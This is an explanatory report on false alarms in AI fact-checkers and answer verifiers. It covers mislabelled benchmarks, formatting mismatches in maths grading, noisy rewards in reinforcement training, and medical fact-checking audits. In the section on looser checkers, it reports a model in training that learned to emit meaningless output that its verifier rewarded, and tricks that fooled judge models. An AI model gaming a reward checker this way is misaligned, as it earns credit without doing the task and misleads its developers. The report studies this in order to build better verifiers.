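By contrast, *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports* (Yao, Sun and Xue, 2025) found that models judging claims without a reference source did better on true claims than on false ones. The researchers had GPT-4o and GLM-4, a Chinese model, write news stories from prompts containing factual mistakes, then extracted 1,337 claims for the models to judge. When the researchers gave GPT-4 search results for some of the claims, it left fewer of them unjudged and gave more right verdicts, but it also gave more wrong ones, partly because some results were irrelevant or of poor quality.

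Yao and colleagues suspect that the models handle true claims better because their training data contains more about them. FINAL reports evidence of a similar effect even when the model has a source to consult. In that benchmark, the errors that models most often missed were true details that the source didn't mention. When annotators replaced such details with similar but false ones, GPT-4o caught 88% of the replacements. Models seem to accept familiar facts more easily, which suggests that a correct but unfamiliar claim may be more likely to raise a false alarm.

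The instructions matter at least as much. Seo and colleagues tested models on claims whose correct label was debatable. With plain instructions, GPT-4o accepted 83% of the claims whose source was incomplete or indirect and 83% of those whose wording was vague or ambiguous. With nine worked examples added to the instructions, it accepted 67% of the first group and 57% of the second. Its score on clear-cut claims also improved, so the examples had not simply made it reject everything more often.

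These results don't show a general bias towards rejection. The same model can be lenient with one set of instructions and strict with another, so developers need to remeasure false alarms after changing the model or its instructions.

### When the label is wrong

Peisakhovsky and colleagues found errors in 128 (26%) of the 500 summaries that DeFacto labelled consistent. A perfect checker would have flagged all 128, so it would have appeared to have a 26% false-alarm rate when scored against DeFacto's labels. The researchers also removed unclear cases, which left 284 of the 500 in FINAL as error-free.

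InFi-Check may have the same problem on a smaller scale. Three annotators reviewed 20 of its supposedly correct summaries and found real errors in two. That is a very small sample, but if a tenth of all 252 summaries were faulty, there would be about 25 of them, nearly as many as the 27 that the Llama version appeared to flag wrongly. The annotators' review doesn't show whether the checker flagged the faulty summaries. If it flagged many of them, its real false-alarm rate is much lower than 10.7%.

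Seo and colleagues looked for bad labels in 1,749 claims from 14 benchmarks. Four language models judged every claim, and the researchers selected those where at least one model disagreed with the human label. Three more automated judges then examined the reasoning behind the disagreements and kept 344 claims where that reasoning seemed sound. Two people read each of these, which took about four minutes per claim. They concluded that 117 labels were wrong, 159 claims were ambiguous, and the model was clearly mistaken in only 68 cases.

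Wrong labels can also hide false alarms or exaggerate missed errors. In this audit, most of the corrections went in the opposite direction from those in FINAL. After the researchers corrected labels and removed ambiguous claims, the number of claims labelled unsupported fell from about 870 to 693, while the number labelled supported rose slightly. Many of the original annotators had labelled supported claims as unsupported, so a checker that rightly accepted those claims would have been counted as missing errors.

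The corrections also moved MiniCheck, a small specialized model, from second place to fifth among the nine checkers, behind three larger models it had seemed to beat.

About 16% of the claims had wrong or ambiguous labels, but Seo and colleagues warn against applying that figure to the full benchmarks. They had already filtered out many unverifiable statements and balanced the labels. They also didn't inspect claims on which all four models agreed with the original label, so they would have missed any mistake the models shared with the annotators.

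Correcting labels can't resolve disagreement over ambiguous claims. The two best models in the audit, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gave the same verdict on 85% of the clear claims but only 69% of the ambiguous ones. For ambiguous claims, the measured false-alarm rate depends partly on which annotator supplied the label.

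## Formatting mismatches: tests with answer keys, and the effect on training

Mathematics problems remove most of the ambiguity about labels. If a checker rejects 0.028672 because the answer key has 448/15625, anyone with a calculator can confirm that the two are equal and differ only in format. It is harder to tell why a checker wrongly flagged a news summary, because the cause might be poor retrieval, a bad label or a real disagreement about what the source implies.

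Answer keys also make large tests practical, because researchers can generate hundreds of thousands of answers and re-examine only the rejected ones. However, the two language models that re-graded answers for *TinyV* also found three questions with a wrong key.

### How a checker rejects 0.028672

These two numbers answer a question about seven islands, each with a one-in-five chance of holding treasure. The question asks for the probability that exactly four of them do. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* includes the full response from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model from Alibaba. The model picks the right formula, writes a short program to evaluate it, and puts 0.028672 in a box as its final answer. The key gives 448/15625, which is exactly equal to 0.028672.

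The usual three steps of a rule-based checker treat this answer as follows:

1. **Extraction.** The program finds the last box in the response and ignores everything else, including the reasoning. If the model forgets the box, a strict checker rejects the answer at this point.
2. **Normalisation.** The program rewrites both answers in a standard notation. The key is in LaTeX, a typesetting language for mathematics, so the program might turn its fraction command into "448/15625". It has nothing to change in "0.028672".
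3. **Comparison.** A program that compares characters sees two different strings and rejects the answer. A program that evaluates both as numbers divides 448 by 15,625, gets 0.028672 and accepts it.

The paper also reports how two checkers besides the exact-match rule graded the answer. Math-Verify, a program from the AI company Hugging Face that evaluates expressions, accepted it. A language model acting as judge rejected it, although language models can in principle recognize that a fraction and its decimal are equal.

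Comparing numbers also requires deciding how much difference to allow. In the response, the program's output has a stray 1 after a long row of zeros, a normal side effect of how computers store decimals. If the model had copied that output into the box, a test for strict equality would have rejected it.

### The kinds of mismatch

*TinyV* sorts such rejections into seven classes with 31 subtypes. A language model, Grok 3 Mini, assigned the classes to questions on which a rule-based checker had rejected at least one correct answer. The most common class was language differences, where the key or the answer contained ordinary words. Formatting problems, such as missing spaces, came second. Notation differences came third, for example when one side used an interval and the other an inequality.

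The table arranges mismatches by what a checker has to do to recognize the answer. Most of the examples are invented.

| Kind | Answer key | Correct answer | What the checker must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spacing and symbols | x ≥ 3 | [3, ∞) | Translate between notations |
| Fractions and decimals | 1/3 | 12/36 | Evaluate both |
| Units and scale | 3 hours | 180 minutes | Convert |
| Rounding | 2/3 | 0.667 | Allow a tolerance |
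| Dates | July 16, 1969 | 1969-07-16 | Recognize both as dates |
| Names | United States | USA | Know the alias |
| Order of items | 2 and 5 | 5, 2 | Know that order doesn't matter |
| Extra words | 42 | 42 apples in total | Find the part that answers the question |

A programmer can handle spacing with one rule, but other mismatches depend on the question. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem that asks for an angle, where the key gives π/4 and the model answers 45°. These are the same angle in different units. If the model had left out the degree sign, the checker would have needed the question to identify 45 as an angle.

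Another of their examples needs algebra. The problem is to count the points inside an n-sided polygon where two diagonals cross, given that no three diagonals meet at one point. The key uses a compact symbol for the number of ways to choose four of the n corners, and the model writes the same quantity as n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24. The formulas are equal for every n, but a checker can't compare them unless it can interpret the symbol.

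The same problem occurs in grading computer code when tests replace an answer key. Suppose a task requires a function that rejects negative prices but doesn't specify an error message. If a hidden test checks for an exact message, it will fail a program that meets every requirement but words the message differently.

### The same mismatches in prose

A prose claim can contain several of these mismatches at once. Suppose a chatbot writes that a company had revenue of "$1.2bn", and the reference table, headed "$ millions", lists 1,187. To accept the claim, a checker has to apply the heading to the number, convert millions to billions, and treat 1.2 as a fair rounding of 1.187. If the retrieval step returns the row without its heading, the checker can't confirm the claim, however well it compares numbers, because the units are missing.

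Mathematics problems often specify the form of the answer, and the training instructions specify where to put it. A person who asks about revenue gives no such instructions, so the writer chooses the unit, the rounding and the wording. Extra words also matter more in prose. Removing "apples in total" from an answer of 42 is harmless, but "about $1.2bn", "at least $1.2bn" and "almost $1.2bn" are different claims, and the last two can't both be true of the same figure. The over-literal readings in the FINAL benchmark are the same kind of mismatch in ordinary vocabulary, such as objecting to "lifted off" because the source uses "launched".

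The tests with answer keys therefore can't measure the false-alarm rate for prose, but they show that checkers reject correct answers only because of how they are written, even when the answers are short and the truth is not in doubt.

### When normalisation hides a real error

Normalisation can fail in two ways. A false alarm occurs when two answers mean the same thing but have different normalised forms, and the checker treats the difference as an error. A missed error occurs when two answers mean different things but have the same normalised form. A normalisation rule is safe for a question if it never gives the same form to two answers with different meanings.

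By that definition, removing the spaces around a comma is almost always safe. Reducing 12/36 to 1/3 is safe unless the question asks for the fraction in its lowest terms.

Ignoring formatting is riskier with percentages. If an interest rate of 4% rises by 5%, it becomes 4.2%, but if it rises by 5 percentage points, it becomes 9%. A program that strips "%" and "percentage points" before comparing numbers is left with 5 in both cases and accepts a serious error.

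Several other common rules are safe for some questions and harmful for others:

- Sorting a list is fine for the solutions of an equation, but the coordinates (2, 5) and (5, 2) are different points.
- Standardizing dates is fine when the month is written out, but 03/04/2026 is 3 April in Britain and March 4 in the United States.
- Dropping punctuation from numbers turns 1,234 into 1234, as intended, but does the same to 1.234.
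- Removing typesetting can turn 10⁵ into 105.
- A tolerance of 1% suits many physical measurements, but it would let 2010 pass for 2026.

Converting units is safer than deleting them. A checker that converts 3 hours to 180 minutes will still reject an answer of 3 minutes, while one that deletes the units will accept it. Conversion doesn't help when one side has no unit, as in a table row without its heading. The checker then has to find the missing unit or mark the answer as undecided, because a guess may lead it to reject a correct answer or accept a wrong one.

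### How often rule-based checkers reject correct answers

Huang and colleagues tested three rule-based checkers that developers use in training. They took 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics datasets, had several models answer them, and used GPT-4o to decide which answers were right. Two people also graded 1,000 answers, including some from a fifth dataset, WebInstruct-Verified, which covers subjects such as physics and finance. Their grades agreed closely with GPT-4o's.

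The table gives the false-alarm rates on answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open reasoning model.

| Dataset | VERL checker | Qwen-Math checker | Math-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 8% | 5% | 5% |
| ORZ-Math | 11% | 6% | 5% |
| DeepScaleR | 14% | 6% | 6% |
| Skywork-OR1 | 22% | 14% | 12% |
| WebInstruct-Verified | 65% | 42% | 53% |

The VERL checker mostly compares characters, while the other two interpret LaTeX. On the four mathematics datasets, interpreting LaTeX removed at least a third of the false alarms. Many false alarms remained on WebInstruct-Verified, where answers take more varied forms. Math-Verify, which correctly accepted 0.028672, rejected more than half of the correct answers there.

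These checkers rarely accept a wrong answer. Even on WebInstruct-Verified, 98% to 100% of the answers they accepted were right. Their rules for treating two answers as equal are cautious, so the checkers miss few real errors but raise many false alarms.

Huang and colleagues also found more false alarms on answers from stronger models. Math-Verify rejected an average of about 8% of correct answers from two stronger models that reason at length. They suggest that stronger models solve harder problems, whose answers are harder for rules to compare. If so, flag precision falls faster as models improve than it would from having fewer wrong answers alone.

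*TinyV* reports a more alarming figure for a different measure, the share of rejected answers that were correct. It collected 226,000 answers that a rule-based program called Prime Verifier had rejected, all with a final answer in the required box. Two language models re-graded them, and an answer counted as correct only if both judged it correct. By that standard, 87,000 answers, or 38.5%, were correct. A manual check of 200 of these found only one mistake.

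That 38.5% is the share of flags that were false. The false-alarm rate was probably much lower. The model gave four answers to each of the dataset's problems, of which there are a little over 250,000, so there were about a million answers in total. If the checker accepted nearly all of the rest, it rejected roughly 10% of correct answers. That rate is similar to those for the mathematics datasets above, but false flags made up a large share of all flags because only about 14% of the answers were wrong.

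*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* compares a rule-based checker with a language-model judge on answers to 500 problems:

| | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 52 | 0 |
| Language-model judge | 81 | 168 |

The paper's figures for the rejections, 10.4% and 16.2%, are shares of all 500 answers, so they understate the false-alarm rates, which should be shares of the correct answers only. Elsewhere in the paper, the same model scores about 52% on these problems. If about half of the answers were right, the rule-based checker rejected roughly 20% of the correct answers and the judge roughly 30%, and the judge also accepted about two-thirds of the wrong ones. It accepted one response that consisted mostly of empty answer boxes.

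That judge was unusually poor, so its result doesn't show that language models are worse graders in general. When Huang and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model, judge answers to DeepScaleR problems, it rejected about 6% of the correct answers, the same as Math-Verify, and more than 99% of the answers it accepted were right.

### What a rejected correct answer does to training

In ordinary grading, a false alarm lowers a score. In training, it also changes the model. All three papers use a form of reward training called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which scores each answer against the model's other answers to the same question:

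score = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and answers with negative scores less likely. Suppose a model gives eight answers, of which three are correct. With accurate rewards, each correct answer scores +1.29 and each wrong one −0.77. If the checker rejects one correct answer because it is a decimal, that answer scores −0.58, as do the wrong ones, and the two accepted answers rise to +1.73. Training now discourages a correct solution and pushes the model harder towards the accepted form.

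When only one of the eight answers is correct, a false alarm on that answer makes all eight rewards 0. Every score is then 0, and the model learns nothing from the question. Hard questions are the most likely to have only one correct answer among the eight, and they are also the questions a model can learn the most from.

*TinyV* measured how often this happened while two models were trained on 5,000 hard problems. Early in training, Prime Verifier found no correct answer to about 50% of the questions, but after re-grading, only about 35% had none. The model had solved the other 15% at least once and received no credit.

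By the end of training, 47% of the questions for one model and 51% for the other had produced at least one false alarm. The researchers took the steady rise as a sign that models try more varied formats as they learn. But the figure is cumulative, so it would rise even if the false-alarm rate stayed the same. A more useful measurement is the share of answers affected at each step, which was up to about 20% on average.

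Their remedy, also called TinyV, is a small language model that re-examines the answers a rule-based checker rejects. Adding it sped up training and raised the share of problems solved by up to 10% on HardVerify-Math, a benchmark the same researchers built from problems whose answers are hard to check by rule. This best result came from a test designed around the problem TinyV addresses, but scores also rose on established mathematics benchmarks.

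False alarms can also affect which problems developers use for training. According to the paper, developers often leave out problems that rule-based checkers handle badly. In its experiments, models trained on questions with easily checked answers did poorly on questions whose answers were hard to check.

### Correcting for a known rate of false alarms

Another approach leaves the checker alone and adjusts the training. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* treats the checker as a source of random mistakes. Let f be the false-alarm rate and m the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts. A correct answer then earns an average reward of 1 − f, and a wrong one earns m. The gap between them is

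(1 − f) − m = 1 − f − m

If the checker rejects a fraction f = 20% of correct answers and accepts a fraction m = 10% of wrong ones, correct answers receive an average reward of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.1. The gap is then 0.7, instead of the 1 that an error-free checker would give. If f and m add up to 100%, the gap is zero and the rewards don't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

The first correction replaces each reward with (reward − m) / (1 − f − m). In the example, an accepted answer counts as about 1.29 and a rejected one as about −0.14. The average corrected reward is exactly 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, as it would be with a perfect checker. But the method needs both error rates, and when 1 − f − m is small, dividing by it magnifies random variation in the rewards.

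The second correction needs only f. It gives an accepted answer a weight of f and a rejected answer a weight of f − 1, which are 0.2 and −0.8 in the example. The average weights are

- correct answer: 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × (−0.8) = 0
- wrong answer: 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × (−0.8) = −0.7

On average, training then has no direct effect on correct answers and makes wrong ones less likely. Since the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, correct answers still become more likely.

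To estimate f during training, the researchers sent a random tenth of the rejected answers to TinyV and multiplied the number it overturned by ten to estimate how many correct answers had been rejected. They divided this estimate by the total number of correct answers, which they calculated by adding the estimate to the number of accepted answers. This assumed that the rule-based checker almost never accepts a wrong answer.

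They compared five versions of four small models. The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks. "Appeals" means that TinyV rechecked a sample of the rejected answers and restored the reward for those it judged correct.

| Model | Untrained | Rule-based checker | Model judge | Rules and appeals | Rules, appeals and correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
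| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The correction added between 1.4 and 2.4 points to the rule-based result. Appeals alone gave a lower average than the rule-based checker for three of the four models, which counts against the idea that restoring lost rewards is enough. One possible reason is that the system re-examined only about a tenth of the rejected answers. A correct answer in an unexpected format therefore earned a reward only some of the time.

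The researchers also estimated the rule-based checker's false-alarm rate during training at about 78%, far above what tests on finished answers usually find. They based the estimate on TinyV's verdicts, but calibration against known answers barely changed it. The checker may have been much stricter about format than the ones Huang and colleagues tested, or the model may have written its answers in forms that the rules handled badly.

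### Random mistakes and mistakes that depend on format

Under the noise model, if false alarms affect correct answers at random and f and m add up to less than 100%, correct answers still receive more reward on average than wrong ones. Training should therefore still move in the right direction, only more slowly.

Experiments with artificial noise, in which the researchers flipped rewards at random while training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, gave a much worse result. The model averaged 20.3 on the six benchmarks before training and 31.8 after training with accurate rewards.

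| Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | No correction | First correction | Second correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 27.0 | 31.5 | 31.1 |
| 20% | 10% | 20.4 | 31.1 | 31.6 |
| 30% | 15% | 17.2 | 29.4 | 30.7 |
| 40% | 20% | 14.5 | 26.4 | 30.5 |

With a false-alarm rate of 20%, training had almost no effect, and at higher rates it made the model worse. But the experiment can't show how much of the damage came from false alarms, because it also raised the share of wrong answers accepted. Accepting wrong answers may do more harm. If all eight answers to a question are wrong and the checker accepts one by accident, that answer scores +2.65, so training strongly reinforces an error.

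GRPO normally subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation, which would cancel either correction, so the researchers left that step out of the corrected runs. Part of the gain could have come from this change. But in a separate test, they left the step out of both the corrected and uncorrected runs, and the second correction still raised the score on one benchmark, MATH-500, from 55% to 69%.

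Real formatting mismatches are systematic. If the answer key lists 448/15625, a checker that compares characters will reject 0.028672 every time, so a model can get more reward by changing its notation than by improving its mathematics. Learning the preferred notation is harmless if users want fractions, but it wastes training if they don't care.

The researchers imitated this by making the chance of a false alarm depend on format. Their simulated checker rejected 5% of correct answers in a standard format and 45% in riskier ones, such as decimals or answers without a box. It also accepted 20% of wrong answers. The model's average benchmark score fell to 17.6 without a correction and rose to about 31 or 32 with either correction. Both corrections assume a single average false-alarm rate, so it is encouraging that they worked when the rate varied by format. In theory they can leave some bias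 towards the favoured format, and the benchmark averages don't measure how much remained.

### Looser checkers and models that exploit them

Huang and colleagues tried to reduce the number of correct answers that strict rules reject by using a two-stage checker. Math-Verify examined each answer first, and a language model made the final decision on only the ones it rejected. This keeps the rules' reliable acceptances and gives answers in unusual formats a second check.

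Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on DeepScaleR problems with several checkers. The model averaged 41.0 on six mathematics benchmarks before training, 55.0 after training with Math-Verify alone, and 57.3 when a small unmodified language model reviewed Math-Verify's rejections. The review added about 26% to the training time, but training longer with the rule-based checker alone did not close the gap. On WebInstruct-Verified, where Math-Verify rejects more than half of correct answers, training with a two-stage checker that used a different reviewing model gained 3.6 points on a test of graduate-level science.

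The researchers then fine-tuned their own reviewing model to grade more accurately. Among the answers Math-Verify had rejected, it recovered 62% of the correct ones, up from 49% before fine-tuning, and a larger share of the answers it accepted were correct. But it did worse than the original version when used to train another model. After about 450 rounds, the rewards it gave rose sharply, while GPT-4o's independent grades for the same answers fell. The model being trained had learned to produce meaningless output that the checker accepted. That model's best average before the collapse was 55.6, barely above the 55.0 from rules alone. On WebInstruct-Verified, training with the same checker left the model scoring slightly lower than before any training.

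The static test failed to predict this because it used ordinary answers. A model under training keeps producing new answers and repeats whatever earns a reward, so a weakness that affects few ordinary answers can come to affect most of the model's answers. Huang and colleagues found that simple tricks also easily fooled many other language models, including the unmodified one that had worked well in training. They suspect that the model they were training was too weak to find the unmodified model's flaws, and that a stronger one might find them.

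A checker that gives its verdict without first writing out its reasoning did better. In one training run, its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's independent grades. That is a single run with a small model, but the same checker also resisted nearly all the tricks in a separate test.

Developers have a reason to tolerate some false alarms in training. Rejecting a correct answer usually loses one useful example, although rejecting a whole format can teach the model to avoid that format. A wrong answer that the checker reliably accepts can dominate training, because the model will keep producing it.

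## Human audits of flagged claims and of the rewriting that follows

When a flag triggers an automatic rewrite, a false alarm can change a correct answer without anyone noticing. To find out how often this happened in their cardiology system, Masimov and colleagues examined all 606 claims that the checker refuted on its first pass and found that fewer than half contained a real error.

### How the audit worked

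The test used 160 questions about four European guidelines on heart disease. Of these, 100 described a patient based on a published case report, and 60 asked about specific facts such as treatment thresholds. GPT-5.4 answered from memory in six or seven sentences, so that errors would occur naturally. GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller and much cheaper model, split the answers into claims and checked each one against the guidelines.

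The researchers compared four ways of finding passages for the checker:

- **Long passages.** They divided the guidelines into 525 passages and kept whole tables together.
- **Short passages.** They divided the same text into 1,035 passages, with one recommendation in each.
- **Short passages, right guideline.** The search covered only the guideline that the question was about.
- **Short passages, right section.** The search covered only the relevant section of that guideline.

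The researchers ran all 160 questions through each set-up three times, producing 1,920 final answers. Many of the 606 flags were repeats, so the researchers grouped them into 160 distinct claims and compared each with the guidelines. A practising internist then reviewed the 62 claims the researchers had provisionally labelled as real errors, and confirmed 59.

### What the flags pointed to

| Audit verdict | Flags | Share of flags | Distinct claims |
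|---|---|---|---|
| Real error | 284 | 47% | 59 |
| Checker's mistake | 235 | 39% | 75 |
| Correct according to another source | 50 | 8% | 18 |
| Matches another edition of the guideline | 37 | 6% | 8 |

The share of flags that were correct ranged from 44.7% with long passages to 50.6% with short passages from the right section. Restricting the search to the right section also raised the number of correct flags from 72 to 78, so it improved the checker rather than just making it more lenient. But this worked because the researchers knew which section each question came from, which a doctor's question may not reveal.

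Most of the real errors were close to what the guideline said. Of the 59 distinct errors, 25 were wrong numbers and 14 misstated the strength or logic of a recommendation. Only six cited a part of the guideline for something it didn't contain. A checker must be strict about small differences to catch such errors, but it must also recognize when a difference in units or wording doesn't matter.

The audit may understate precision somewhat. The internist reviewed only the claims provisionally labelled as real errors, so any real error the researchers had mislabelled as a checker's mistake would have stayed mislabelled. When GPT-5.4 judged the flagged claims from the same passages, it also refuted 113 of the 235 claims labelled as checker's mistakes. If it were right about all 113, precision would be about 66% instead of 47%. The study also relied on one clinician, one medical field and one small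 checking model, so other systems could do much better or worse.

### Estimating the false-alarm rate

The internist also judged 100 accepted claims without seeing any model's verdict, and found five that were wrong. The sample deliberately included extra claims that GPT-5.4 had disputed. After adjusting for this, Masimov and colleagues estimated that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong, with a plausible range of 0.7% to 6.7%. By that estimate, a flagged claim was about 15 times as likely to be wrong as an accepted one.

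The system accepted 14,274 claims, so about 452 of them were wrong and 13,822 were correct. If these claims came from the same first passes as the 606 flags, which the paper doesn't state, the rates are roughly

- false-alarm rate: 235 / (235 + 13,822) = 1.7%
- detection rate: 284 / (284 + 452) = 39%
- base rate: (284 + 452) / (606 + 14,274) = 4.9%

The false-alarm rate rises to 2.3% if flags on claims that match another source or edition also count as false alarms. Either way, the checker flagged only about one correct claim in 50, but because errors were so rare, fewer than half of its flags pointed to a real one. The detection rate is much less certain and could be anywhere from 23% to 75%, depending on how many errors the checker accepted.

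### What a false flag does to a correct claim

The rewriting model receives the claim that the checker marked as refuted, the checker's one-line reason, and instructions to fix that problem and keep everything else. If the claim was correct, there is no error to fix. Suppose an answer correctly says that a treatment is for patients under 65, but the checker has found a passage about a different group with a limit of 75. The rewriting model might change 65 to 75, which is wrong, or write "younger patients", which is vague. If it keeps 65, the checker may flag the claim again.

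All three happened in the cardiology study. The table shows what became of the 160 distinct claims.

| Outcome | Real errors | Checker's mistakes | Correct by another source | Another edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct in the final answer | 38 | 18 | 3 | 6 |
| Weakened | 8 | 17 | 11 | 0 |
| Made wrong by rewriting | 4 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Kept despite the flag | 1 | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| Still flagged after three rounds | 6 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
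| Varied between runs or set-ups | 2 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 59 | 75 | 18 | 8 |

Rewriting corrected 38 of the 59 real errors but spoiled 15 of the 75 claims that the checker had flagged by mistake. It also weakened 17 of those 75 and 11 of the 18 claims that were correct according to another source. Weakened claims are less informative, though usually safe.

In 85% to 95% of cases, depending on the set-up, the checker eventually accepted every claim. The resulting answers were not necessarily correct. The rewriting model may have fixed the error, made the claim too vague to refute, or replaced it with an error that the checker missed.

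Whether rewriting helps overall depends partly on flag precision. Let r be the share of flagged real errors that rewriting fixes, and s the share of falsely flagged claims that it spoils. Rewriting fixes more claims than it spoils when

flag precision > s / (r + s)

In this study, r was 64% and s was 20%, so precision had to be above about 24%, and it was. But if the answering model improved until only 1% of its claims were wrong, the estimated rates above would give a precision of about 19%, and the same checker and rewriting model would spoil more claims than they fixed. This calculation treats a spoiled claim and a fixed one as equally important. It also ignores weakened claims, and counting those would raise the required precision.

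### The errors left in final answers

The checker still refuted 76 claims in the final answers. Of these, 27 were false alarms. The other 49 were real errors:

- 26 were original errors that rewriting had failed to fix.
- 17 were errors that the correction process had introduced.
- 3 came from a different edition of the guideline.
- 3 were other new errors.

The correction process introduced 35% of the real errors that the checker was still flagging at the end. If a developer showed doctors the remaining flags, more than a third would be false alarms.

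The 49 errors appeared in 32 of the 1,920 final answers, or 1.7%. Masimov and colleagues call this a reduction of roughly an order of magnitude, but they compare 284 flagged errors with 32 answers. If claims are counted both before and after, the number fell from 284 to 49, a reduction of 83%.

The 1.7% also excludes wrong claims that the checker accepted, estimated at 452, or about one for every four answers. If they all survived into the final answers, total errors fell from about 736 to 501, or by roughly a third. The true reduction may be smaller, because this count excludes any claim that rewriting made wrong and the checker then accepted. The system removed many more errors than it added, but far more than 1.7% of its answers probably still contained an error.

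### Agreement as a sign that a flag is right

Masimov and colleagues looked for signs that could separate good flags from bad ones, including the number of retrieval set-ups that flagged the same claim.

| Set-ups that flagged the claim | Distinct claims | Share that were real errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 26% |
| 2 | 35 | 23% |
| 3 | 20 | 35% |
| 4 | 55 | 56% |

Agreement among the set-ups helped noticeably only when all four flagged the claim. A system that acted only on unanimous flags would have caught 31 of the 59 distinct errors but would also have flagged 24 other claims. The same small model read the claim in every set-up, so it could repeat a misreading even when the passages changed.

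A second model's verdict was more useful. GPT-5.4 refuted 383 of the 606 flagged claims, and 234 of those 383 were real errors. Acting only on flags that both models supported would have raised precision from 47% to 61%, keeping 82% of the correct flags and removing 54% of the others. GPT-5.4 had also written the answers, so it may have repeated some of its mistakes when checking them. A model from another company might be a better second judge.

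Disagreement can also point to missed errors. GPT-5.4 disputed 11 of 300 accepted claims, and three of those 11 were wrong, compared with two of 89 accepted claims that it didn't dispute. Across all the accepted claims, a reviewer who read only the disputed ones would read about 520 and find about 140 errors. These estimates rest on very few claims, but the reviewer would find errors much faster than one who read accepted claims at random.

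A single run of the check flagged 36% to 41% of the 59 distinct errors, while three runs together flagged 71% to 80%, so the paper recommends combining runs. However, each run seems to have started with a newly written answer, so a single run may have missed some errors only because its answer didn't contain them. Combining runs also combines their false alarms, and the paper doesn't report how many this adds.

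### Higher precision in an oncology system

*Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering through Atomic Fact Checking* (Vladika, Domres and colleagues, 2025) reports much higher precision for a similar system. GPT-4o answers a medical question using guideline passages, checks each claim against newly retrieved passages, and rewrites the claims it rejects. Medical experts judged its verdicts and compared the answers before and after rewriting.

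| Questions | Detection rate | Flag precision | Answers improved | Answers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer (used to develop the system) | 78% | 66% | 20% | 8% |
| Prostate and breast cancer | 47% | 100% | 12% | 0% |
| Real cases from a hospital tumour board | 44% | 97% | 40% | 6% |
| Neurology | 52% | 86% | 10% | 4% |

Several differences could explain the gap between the two studies. GPT-4o may be a better checker than GPT-4.1-mini, and answers based on guideline passages are more likely to follow the guideline's wording. The experts in the oncology study also judged whether the checker's verdict was correct, which may have made them more inclined to agree with it. And the percentages are based on few flags. On the development questions, the checker raised roughly 26 correct flags and 13 false ones.

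During development, adding four worked examples to the instructions raised the detection rate from 44% to 78% but lowered precision from 95% to 61%. The researchers chose to accept the additional false alarms, arguing that the rewriting step could dismiss them.

Their results with GPT-4o support this. The paper reports that rewriting "falsified" none of the falsely flagged claims, which seems to mean that it made none of them wrong. For the six other models they tested, the figure ranged from zero to 50%, although each model raised only a few false alarms. In the cardiology study, GPT-5.4 spoiled a fifth of such claims, although it is a newer model. One possible reason is that the oncology system retrieves guideline passages for the rewriting step, while the cardiology system gives its rewriting model only the checker's reason for flagging the claim. A model with access to the source is more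 likely to detect that the original claim was right.

### Clinicians disagree about unsupported claims

Both audits treat expert judgement as the standard, but experts often disagree about the kind of claim that a checker flags. In *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025), 25 clinicians spent 1,618 hours labelling 13,290 statements from summaries of hospital stays. Three clinicians compared each statement with the patient's records and marked it "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Not Addressed".

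The clinicians agreed on 85% to 89% of statements in machine-written summaries, depending on whether the researchers had split the text into sentences or smaller claims. Among statements that at least one clinician labeled "Not Supported", they agreed on 31% to 34%. Part of this drop is due to how the group was selected, because a single objection was enough to include a statement. Still, an audit with one expert can't measure how many of that expert's labels a colleague would dispute.

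The checker in this study, based on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, matched the clinicians' final labels on up to 92.7% of sentences in machine-written summaries. When the same set-up retrieved only five facts from the patient's records per sentence, it agreed with the clinicians 73% of the time, and agreement rose steadily as the number of facts increased to 50. Since the records supported most of these sentences, many of the disagreements with five facts were probably false alarms in which the supporting fact existed but wasn't retrieved. The cardiology checker also used only five passages per claim, though these were longer than VeriFact's facts.

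Doctors based some statements in their summaries on conversations with patients and on notes from other departments that were missing from the dataset. The records don't support these statements, but a doctor who remembers the conversation will see a flag on one of them as a false alarm.

### Models that abandon correct answers on review

A model can also change a correct answer to a wrong one without a separate checker, when a developer asks it to review its own work. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, criticize the answer and answer again. In a second version, they used the answer key to stop the process as soon as an answer was correct. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

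| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | Reviewing only wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

Every score fell when the models reviewed all their answers, but rose when they reviewed only the wrong ones. The answer key identified the wrong answers with no false alarms, so the models could not abandon a correct one. Some of the gain on the common-sense test probably came from extra guesses, because the questions were multiple choice and another attempt meant that the previous answer was wrong.

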